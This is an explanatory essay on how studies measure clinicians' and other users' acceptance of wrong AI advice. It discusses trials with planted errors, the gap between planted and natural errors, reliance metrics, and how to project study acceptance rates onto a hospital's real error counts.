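Researchers therefore can't assume that asking for a first answer is harmless. If the real tool shows its advice immediately, a study that asks for an answer first may understate how often users follow the tool's mistakes. Researchers can check by asking a random half of the participants for a first answer and comparing the two halves' final answers. If the final answers differ, the first answers still show how advice changes minds, but the acceptance rate for the real tool should come from the half who saw the advice immediately.

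### The Lahore trials

Many medical trials compare only the final scores of two groups, without collecting first answers. One example is a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences. The researchers disclosed in its registration that some of the advice would be flawed. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to prompt language models and evaluate their output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, use conventional resources, or both. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 received unmodified recommendations for all six.

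The physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. According to the trial's Lahore University of Management Sciences registration, they could earn points for every part of the answer, including partly correct findings. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

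*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the group with unmodified advice and 73.3% for the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with unmodified advice chose the correct diagnosis as the most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

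The flawed advice almost certainly lowered the scores, but the size of the effect may be less certain than the published interval suggests. If all 44 physicians finished all six cases, they gave 264 answers. A simple comparison of 264 answers from 264 different people would give an interval slightly wider than the published one. Six answers from one physician usually provide less information than six from different people, so the published interval may be too narrow unless the adjustment removed a lot of variation between cases.

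The score also measures reliance only indirectly. A physician could lose points by copying the AI's wrong diagnosis, citing a false finding, or becoming unsure and choosing something else. To find out which happened, the researchers could count how often physicians repeated each planted error and compare that with how often the other group made the same error.

In 2026, the same researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences reported their second trial, which tested accuracy figures and colour-coded signals. All 72 physicians, again trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in its advice on three of them. Half the physicians also saw the accuracy figure and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the signals scored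 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is encouraging but may not carry over to natural errors. Other language models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher planted but miss some of ChatGPT's own mistakes because they make them too. If so, the traffic light would be green for some natural errors and might make physicians more confident in them. Comparing the 7.6 points with the 14 from the first trial also doesn't show that the signals prevent half of the harm, because the two trials used different models and neither group in the second trial had error-free advice.

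### Lost help and added harm

Every physician in the first Lahore trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't separate two reasons why the physicians with flawed advice did worse. They lost the help that correct advice would have given them, and the errors may have misled them into mistakes they would not have made alone.

Suppose physicians score 90 with correct advice, 75 with no AI and 62 with wrong advice. The difference between correct and wrong advice is 28 points. Of these, 15 are lost help, because the physicians would have scored only 75 without the AI. The other 13 are added harm, because wrong advice lowered their score from 75 to 62. If physicians working alone had scored 62, all 28 points would have been lost help.

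The distinction matters to a hospital because a tool that is sometimes right can make physicians worse on average only if its wrong advice does harm, rather than just failing to help. With the scores above, each correct suggestion raises the score by 15 points and each wrong one lowers it by 13, so the tool lowers the average score when more than about 54% of its suggestions are wrong. If physicians scored 87 alone, a correct suggestion would raise the score by only three points and a wrong one would lower it by 25, so the tool would lower the average when more than about 11% of its suggestions were wrong.

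A study with an unaided baseline can separate the two effects. In the study of clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, accuracy was 73.0% without AI, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard model raised it by 2.9 points, and systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. A trial that compared only the standard and biased models would have found a difference of 14.2 points, almost the same as the adjusted difference in Lahore, but could not have shown that about four-fifths of it was added harm.

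The split between lost help and harm could be quite different in Lahore. Clinicians in the respiratory study gained little from the standard model, so they had little help to lose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds). Wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, so it did harm as well as removing a large benefit.

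The Lahore figures also understate the effect on the flawed cases. The registered plan was to compare the groups across all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the 14-point difference overall becomes 28 points on the flawed cases, or about 23 using the unadjusted averages. Scores also varied more in the group with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as one would expect if the errors lowered some scores and left others unchanged.

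Doubling the difference may overstate the fall on the flawed cases, because a physician who noticed an error could have started to doubt the correct advice too and lost points on the unaltered cases. But only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on the flawed cases would have fallen by about 40 points.

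The 14 points therefore overestimate the added harm, because they include lost help, and underestimate the total effect on a flawed case. These two problems don't cancel out predictably. Reporting the altered and unaltered cases separately would fix the underestimate, but fixing the overestimate requires physicians who work without AI.

### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed recommendations induced automation bias. One objection is that physicians might do just as badly if they heard the same mistake from a senior colleague or read it in a textbook. In that case, the trial would show that misinformation is harmful but reveal little about automation.

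Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an experiment that tests this objection. They gave eight chest X-rays, each with written advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and inaccurate for two, chosen at random for each physician. Human experts determined all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

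Inaccurate advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it. If Gaube and colleagues had measured only attitudes, they would have wrongly concluded that radiologists resist advice from AI.

This result supports the objection, though not conclusively. Among the non-radiologists, the test for an effect of the label gave a p-value of 0.08, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest difference. The advice was also worded identically under both labels, which isolates the label's effect but excludes any effect of how an AI writes. In the dermatology study, a language model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia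 DBMI. A chatbot might therefore mislead people more than a colleague does because it argues fluently, even if the AI label has no effect.

The objection matters more for explaining the harm than for deciding whether to use a tool. A patient misdiagnosed because of AI advice is still harmed, even if a colleague's advice could have caused the same mistake. But if physicians are inclined to agree with advice from any source, a warning about AI may do less good than giving them time to examine the evidence, and researchers should not describe the effect as specific to AI.

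Gaube and colleagues also classed 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians as "susceptible" because they gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice. Most of them may have done so by chance. The published figures imply that radiologists were wrong on about half of the X-rays with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians on about 62%. If every physician within each group had been equally likely to go wrong, about 25% of the radiologists and 39% of the others would still have been wrong both times.

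### When following wrong advice is reasonable

The measures so far treat following a wrong suggestion as a failure, but it can be a sensible decision that turns out badly. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 75% of wrists, and a program is right about 90%. The question is simply whether a bone is broken, and their mistakes are independent. The doctor and the program will disagree in two situations:

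- The program is right and the doctor is wrong in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases.
- The program is wrong and the doctor is right in 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% of cases.

The doctor and the program disagree on 30% of the X-rays, and the program is right in 22.5 ÷ 30 = 75% of those disagreements. If the doctor cannot tell in which disagreements the program is wrong, she should follow it every time. She will then be right about 90% of all wrists, but her relative self-reliance will be zero.

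Now suppose that the researchers have planted so many errors that the program is right only half the time. It is right and the doctor wrong in 12.5% of cases, and it is wrong and the doctor right in 37.5%. The program is therefore right in only 25% of disagreements, and the doctor should never follow it. More generally, with a doctor's accuracy *h* and a program's accuracy *a*, the program is right in this share of disagreements:

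*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

This is more than half whenever the program is more accurate than the doctor.

A participant who receives no accuracy figure or feedback can't know which situation she is in. If she assumes that the program is as good as a commercial product and follows it in every disagreement, her accuracy falls from 75% to 50% in the second study, although the same policy would have served her well with the program she thought she had. Her decisions may show only that the researchers gave her a misleading picture of the program. Researchers should therefore ask participants how accurate they think the program is and use the answers to interpret the acceptance rate.

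This defence has limits. If a doctor can see that the bone inside a false box is unbroken, she knows more about that wrist than she could learn from the two average accuracies, and she should reject the box even if the program is usually right. She needs to be able to recognise which suggestions to reject.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate that skill from a general tendency to follow advice. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. They compare her score with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and can choose either her answer or the AI's. Reliance loss is the part of the shortfall caused by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the rest, caused by following it in the wrong cases.

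Suppose the doctor with 75% accuracy reads 400 X-rays with the 90% accurate program. They disagree on 120, and the program is right on 90 of these. She follows it on 90 of the 120, which is the ideal number, but it is right on only 70 of the cases where she follows it. Her final accuracy is 87.5%. She would have reached 90% by always following the program, and 97.5% by choosing the right answer in every disagreement.

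If the X-rays contain enough information to settle every disagreement, her entire shortfall from 97.5% is discrimination loss. She accepts 30 of the program's 40 wrong suggestions (75%), including ten where she had made the same mistake herself. Trusting the program less would still make her less accurate unless she also became better at spotting its mistakes, because it is right in 70 of the 90 disagreements in which she follows it. A researcher who looked only at the 75% acceptance rate might miss this and advise her to trust the program less.

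Guo and colleagues found this pattern in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI too often, which lowered their performance slightly, but following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they encouraged over-reliance. The reanalysis suggests that explanations should instead help people tell when the AI is likely to fail.

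The method also shows when a study gives human judgment little chance to contribute. In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would gain little from also considering the participants' answers. Almost any participant who overruled the AI was likely to become less accurate. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing an AI about as accurate as the people using it.

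It is hard to estimate how well a perfectly rational person could do with complex material. Guo and colleagues' main calculations assume that such a person could identify the right answer in every case in the data. This gives an upper bound, which exaggerates how much participants could have achieved. The researchers repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, and say that it confirmed their conclusions. The analysis also requires people's unaided answers, which a researcher has to collect or estimate from a similar group.

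### Choosing the comparison arms

To claim that wrong advice harms people, researchers need three conditions: no AI, correct advice and wrong advice. Other claims need further comparisons.

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Correct advice helps | Correct advice and no AI |
| Wrong advice does harm | Wrong advice and no AI |
| People defer to AI in particular | The same wrong advice, labelled as coming from an AI or from a person |
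| Answering first protects people | Advice before and after the participant's own answer |
| The advice changed people's minds | A second answer with advice and a second answer without it |

People sometimes change their answers just because they look again, so a study that measures switching should include a group who answer twice with no AI. If 5% of that group abandon a right answer, researchers should subtract 5 percentage points from the rate in the AI group before attributing any of it to the AI.

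Researchers who only want to know whether one warning works better than another don't need an unaided group. They can give everyone wrong advice and compare the warnings, as the second Lahore trial did with its traffic lights. They can then say which group did better, but not whether either group did better than it would have without the AI.

Adding an unaided condition doesn't always require more participants. The 44 physicians in the first Lahore trial could each have diagnosed two cases without AI, two with correct advice and two with wrong advice, with the six cases rotated so that each appeared equally often in every condition. This would have produced 88 answers per condition. About 87 per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting 13 points of added harm if scores varied as much as they did in the group with flawed advice, and if answers from the same physician were no more alike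 than answers from different physicians. The researchers would probably need more people, because some of a physician's answers will be similar. They should also put the unaided cases first, since people can carry an AI's mistakes into later work, and give a separate group all six cases without AI to check for effects of practice and tiredness.

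## How realism changes what is found

Suppose a well-designed study shows that doctors follow 60% of the wrong suggestions that researchers planted in the wrist program's advice. A hospital wants to know whether its own doctors would follow the program's real mistakes as often. That depends on how closely the study's errors, system, task, stakes and failure rate match those of ordinary work.

A study can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another, so it makes little sense to call a whole study realistic or unrealistic. Airport screeners look for fake bombs during real shifts, with passengers waiting, but some of the images look fake. An online volunteer may see a mistake that a chatbot really made, but in a quiz where nothing depends on the answer. The table gives the likely effect of each kind of departure from realism on the acceptance rate.

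| Part | The study's acceptance rate is too low if | The study's acceptance rate is too high if |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Planted errors are cruder than real ones | Planted errors are subtler than real ones |
| System | Participants doubt an AI they have never used | The advice lacks the slips and hesitations that give real errors away |
| Task | Participants have one job and no interruptions | Participants lack evidence or colleagues they would normally consult |
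| Stakes | Participants take extra care because researchers are watching | Participants check less because no patient can be hurt |
| Rarity | Errors are frequent enough to make participants wary | Users of the real tool have already learned to distrust it |

### Planted and natural errors

OpenAI collected both seeded and natural errors while training CriticGPT, a language model that looks for mistakes in computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The company paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The natural errors came from ChatGPT code in which an earlier reviewer had pointed out a clear fault. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, and more severe on average.

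The selection process favored harder bugs in the inserted set and easier ones in the natural set, so the comparison doesn't show that planted errors are generally harder to catch. The researchers asked the programmers to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug at least once in three attempts, which removed many easy bugs. The natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already noticed, which excluded the hardest ones.

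Some natural errors had escaped notice. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. A second reviewer without this help lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer that much only 6% of the time. The set of natural bugs left out errors like these, just as the aneurysm study may have left out false marks that radiologists believed.

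Two newer comparisons point the other way, though neither tested people. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review code that describes digital circuits. Each of 42 designs had one version with a real bug, written by an AI code generator, and another with a bug planted by changing a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct version about equally often in both cases. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one is part of code that a model generated to look right.

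Mahmud also found that natural errors need as much checking as planted ones. Six of the supposed bugs in his original collection were not bugs, because the code had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. These six made up half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. In a study of doctors, the same mistake would lead researchers to count doctors as over-reliant for following correct advice.

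*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports a larger gap. The two researchers, who work at an AI company, audited automatic checks that withhold doubtful answers when a language model queries a database. The checks withheld 70% to 100% of planted errors, but only 43.7% of the model's real wrong answers. Each planted error was of a kind that one of the checks was built to catch. In real use, the model more often wrote a valid query that answered a slightly different question. The 43.7% is approximate because another language model judged which answers were wrong, but a few misjudged answers could not explain so large a gap.

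Researchers studying doctors can make the same mistake. If they plant only the failures they already know about, they learn only how well doctors catch those failures.

Software engineers have studied this problem for longer, because they plant faults in programs to find out how good their tests are. They usually make these faults, called mutants, by automatically changing one small piece of code, such as turning a plus into a minus. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) ran thousands of randomly assembled sets of tests on eight programs. The tests caught mutants about as often as real faults, but they were less likely to catch faults that experienced engineers had written by hand than either of the other two kinds.

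The hand-written faults were harder to catch than the real ones, even though the people who wrote them had aimed for realism. But the real faults all came from one program of 5,905 lines and the hand-written ones from seven much smaller programs, so Andrews and colleagues could compare the two only indirectly, by comparing each set with mutants of the same programs.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) later examined many more real faults, 357 that developers had fixed in five Java programs. Of these, 73% were "coupled" to mutants, meaning that tests able to catch those mutants would also catch the real fault. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no corresponding mutant. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of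 the code each test ran.

Later work has mostly supported mutants as a rough substitute for real faults, with exceptions. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants and found them coupled to real high-priority faults. However, *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes a study in which Patterson and colleagues concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for deciding which tests to run first. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. Only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one such mutant. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), nobody had yet systematically tested whether mutants resemble real faults in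 deep-learning systems, the kind of software behind most current AI.

These results apply only partly to AI advice. A software test either passes or fails, while a doctor may accept a wrong answer because the explanation is fluent. Still, the results suggest that the bias depends on how the errors are made. A skilled person trying to be subtle may produce errors that are harder to catch than real ones, while a single mechanical change may produce errors that are easier to catch.

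Researchers can check the errors they seed against a sample of natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes a language model had made in 100 multiplication calculations with 10,000 artificial wrong steps generated for each calculation. Nearly all of the real mistakes appeared among the artificial ones. Yet training a model on such artificial errors did not teach it to correct itself, so errors can match in content and still differ in effect.

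To measure the effect on people, researchers would have to show them both real and planted errors. They could take cases that the wrist program got wrong, write a planted error for each, and give the two versions to different doctors. If the decisions were independent, about 50 on each kind of error would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 85%.

### When the automation fails

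Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long disagreed about whether laboratory results on failing automation apply to professionals. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 studies that varied how much of a task a machine did. With more automation, people did routine work better and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of what the system was doing and performed worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

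Few of those studies involved professionals doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) therefore looked for the lumberjack effect among trained operators in a realistic nuclear-plant scenario. The operators tested the plant's pressure-relief system by hand or with one of three levels of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse and scored higher on the researchers' measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that their results did not support the lumberjack effect.

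Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. A proper test would have had the procedure system recommend a wrong step or miss a critical problem. The equivalent mistake in the wrist study would be to break the X-ray machine and then credit doctors with resisting bad advice from the program.

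They had other objections too. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current readings. And the operators' own ratings did follow the predicted pattern, with operators feeling further removed from the task as automation increased.

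Three of the four people who wrote the reply had also worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result. Their first objection is still decisive where wrong advice is concerned, because the operators never received wrong advice. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open. A laboratory result from students is therefore weak evidence about how badly a trained crew would respond to the same failure.

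In a later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad, and that either fault limits what a model of human performance can explain. They use three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definition and propose a classification with four categories. The table applies these categories to the wrist program with invented examples.

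| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Elementary failure of one part | The program draws a box around a healthy bone |
| Systemic failure between parts | The records system attaches a correct result to the wrong patient |
| Breakdown between person and automation | The program switches to a mode for children's X-rays and the doctor doesn't notice |
| Human or organisational slip | The hospital never explains that a blank image can mean the program failed to run |

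Most seeded errors belong in the first row. A doctor may be good at rejecting false boxes and still act on a correct result that belongs to another patient, because nothing about the box looks wrong. A study of the first kind of error therefore can't show how often doctors accept the other kinds.

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, classify failures by mechanism instead. They separate basic faults, such as a broken sensor, from automation that works as built in a situation its designers never foresaw. Their other two classes are poor coordination with the human operator and interference between several automated functions.

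One example is MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down in two fatal crashes. Its designers and test pilots expected crews to handle a failure with a standard checklist. In practice, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off many alarms, so the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when the software acted. An experimenter who planted only the MCAS failure in an otherwise quiet simulator flight could reasonably have expected crews to perform better than they would with all the alarms.

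Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that safety research needs such a classification. She warns that labels influence who gets the blame after an accident. "Automation failure" directs investigators to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator, but neither draws attention to an organisation that ignored a known problem. She would allow several labels for one incident, so that everyone responsible has to deal with it together.

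Chiou does think the classification is useful as a list of hazards when people test a working system. That is also the best way to use it when designing a seeded-error study. Researchers can go through the categories, note which failures they have planted, and limit their conclusions to those failures.

### Intensive care with mannequin patients

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a task much more realistic than a written case. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians could examine a mannequin, read a working monitor and a paper chart, and question a nurse played by a researcher.

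For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw an AI's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation, and chose again. Finally, the physician decided whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had written all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of a drug.

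| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Patient scenarios completed | 152 | 76 |
| Physician would stop the AI's doses | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average eye fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average eye fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |

The physicians would have let through 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or about 17%. Festor and colleagues report a better result in their abstract, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who asked for another opinion without stopping the advice. Physicians had already wanted another opinion in 40% of scenarios before they saw any advice, so some of those requests were probably unrelated to the AI.

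The gap of 54 percentage points between the 83% and the 29% is better evidence than the 83% alone that these physicians could tell unsafe recommendations from safe ones. A physician who distrusted all AI would have stopped every unsafe recommendation, but also every safe one.

Festor and colleagues did not give the same cases to other physicians on paper, so we can't tell from their results whether doctors are more careful at a bedside than at a screen. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have made physicians stop them more often. They had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, and put them under no time pressure. All of these would lower the acceptance rate. The first patient always came with safe advice, which may have raised it slightly.

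The yes-or-no question may have hidden some of the AI's influence. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the unsafe doses were from normal practice. They found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician could therefore stop the AI's dose, which counted as a success, and still prescribe a dose that the AI had influenced.

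Colleagues can also affect whether people follow AI advice. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the AI. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and let unsafe advice through. A study in which participants work alone leaves out this pressure, as well as the colleague who might have caught the mistake.

The eye-tracking data came from the 19 physicians whose glasses worked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that unsafe advice attracted more attention to the AI screen, nearly all of it to the recommendation. Attention to the explanations increased slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Festor and colleagues add that physicians did not look back at the chart or the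 monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They probably recognised an extreme dose on sight. To catch a dose that was wrong only for that particular patient, they would have had to go back to the chart, and this experiment gives little reason to think they would have.

### When a reliance score misses the point

The intensive-care experiment measured several kinds of behaviour, but many studies record only whether people accepted the advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that such scores miss much of what makes AI useful or useless to clinicians. They give four reasons for objecting to researchers' focus on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance at the AI's own task.

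First, people can use part of a recommendation. A physician may take the AI's advice on fluid and ignore its advice on the vasopressor, and a score with only two options will misclassify her. Second, the AI may have a different role in the hospital than in the study. Doctors who consider a recommendation carefully in an experiment may ignore it at work if it appears only after they have placed the order.

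Third, the AI's task may be only part of the clinician's goal. Suppose the wrist program draws a box where there is no fracture, and the doctor, unsure what to make of it, orders a CT scan. If the study only lets her answer "broken" or "not broken", it might record that she followed wrong advice, although the scan would correct the mistake before it did much harm. Fourth, clinicians may use the AI in ways nobody planned, such as showing its explanation to a patient or citing it to justify a decision to a colleague.

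Sivaraman and colleagues accept that researchers will keep using reliance scores, but want them to choose the behaviour that matters and build the most realistic test of it, for example by having radiologists write a free-text diagnosis as they would for a patient. Their position paper gives reasons and examples but does not measure how far the usual scores mislead.

The first three reasons affect how to interpret an acceptance rate. If a wrong suggestion leads only to another test, the rate overstates the harm. If physicians reject the suggestion but their judgement still shifts towards it, the rate understates the harm. The fourth reason bears on whether a tool is worth having, which is separate from whether it is safe, because a program that helps doctors explain fractures to patients can still lead them to miss some fractures.

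Researchers can respond by tracking what each decision leads to. In the wrist study, they could record whether the doctor ordered a scan, called a specialist or sent the patient home, and estimate how many wrong suggestions would have reached a patient uncorrected. They should also count the cost of unnecessary extra scans, even when those scans catch a mistake.

### Stakes and rarity

The effect of stakes is the hardest of the five to measure, because researchers can't ethically vary how much harm a patient will suffer. Most use money as a substitute. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people followed wrong advice less often when they received payment and feedback, though the design couldn't separate the effects of the two. If fear of harming a patient works the same way, studies in which mistakes have no consequences overestimate how often people follow wrong advice.

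There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A physician in a simulation suite knows that researchers are recording every decision, and can easily ask for a senior opinion. In a real hospital at three in the morning, asking means waking a colleague. With evidence on both sides, stakes alone don't justify adjusting an acceptance rate up or down.

The direction of the effect is clearer for the rarity of errors, since people are more likely to follow an aid's first failure than later ones, and are more likely to miss rare targets. A third of the recommendations in the intensive-care simulation were unsafe, and one group in the first Lahore trial saw planted errors in half of its cases. Both studies therefore probably understate how often people would follow the rare mistakes of a good system.

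### From a study to a hospital

A hospital can use an acceptance rate to estimate how many of a real system's errors will get past its doctors. Suppose the wrist program gives advice on 1,000 patients and is wrong on 2% of them. If doctors follow 60% of the wrong advice, as in the study, the number of errors that pass is:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 12

If doctors follow 85% of the real errors, 17 pass.

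The same doctors could produce both rates without becoming any less careful. Suppose half of the planted errors were subtle and half were obvious, and the doctors followed 90% of the subtle ones and 30% of the obvious ones. Their overall acceptance rate in the study was 60%. If 11 in every 12 of the program's real errors are subtle, their rate in practice will be:

(11/12 × 90%) + (1/12 × 30%) = 85%

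Researchers should therefore report acceptance rates separately for each kind of error, so that a hospital can weight the rates by its own mix of errors. The table shows where each number has to come from.

| Input | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,000 | Hospital records |
| Share of advice that is wrong | 2% | Audit of the program on the hospital's own patients |
| Share of real errors that are subtle | 11 in 12 | The same audit |
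| Acceptance of subtle and obvious errors | 90% and 30% | Experiment |
| Share of these cases that doctors would misread alone | 25% | Experiment, preferably on cases the program really got wrong |
| Change in acceptance with workload, stakes and rarity | Unknown | Real use, or partly from a realistic simulation |
| Share of mistakes that someone corrects later | Unknown | Follow-up of real patients |

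The fifth input shows how many of the mistakes are due to the program. If doctors working alone would misread 25% of the 20 cases, they would make five of these mistakes anyway. The program then adds seven mistakes at the lower acceptance rate and 12 at the higher one. To decide whether to use it, the hospital would also have to count the mistakes the program prevents on the other 980 patients.

An experiment supplies at most two of the seven inputs, and the others can matter more. If the program's true error rate is between 1% and 3%, then between 6 and 18 errors pass at 60% acceptance. Acceptance can't exceed 100%, so at an error rate of 2%, no more than 20 errors can pass, even if the study's 60% is far too low.

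A low acceptance rate can understate the real rate by much more than a high one can. Using the 17% from the intensive-care simulation, a hospital would expect doctors to follow three or four of the 20 errors. If real errors were so subtle that doctors followed all of them, the true number would be nearly six times as high. A reassuring result from an artificial study therefore needs more checking than an alarming one.

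The hospital can check the projection once the program is in use. Specialists would reread the X-rays of 1,000 patients without seeing the program's result or the doctor's decision. They would have to choose the patients at random from everyone the program assessed, not only from those who complained or came back in pain. If they found 20 wrong suggestions and the doctors had followed 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the real acceptance rate would run from about 39% to 78%, which would rule out 85% but not 50%.
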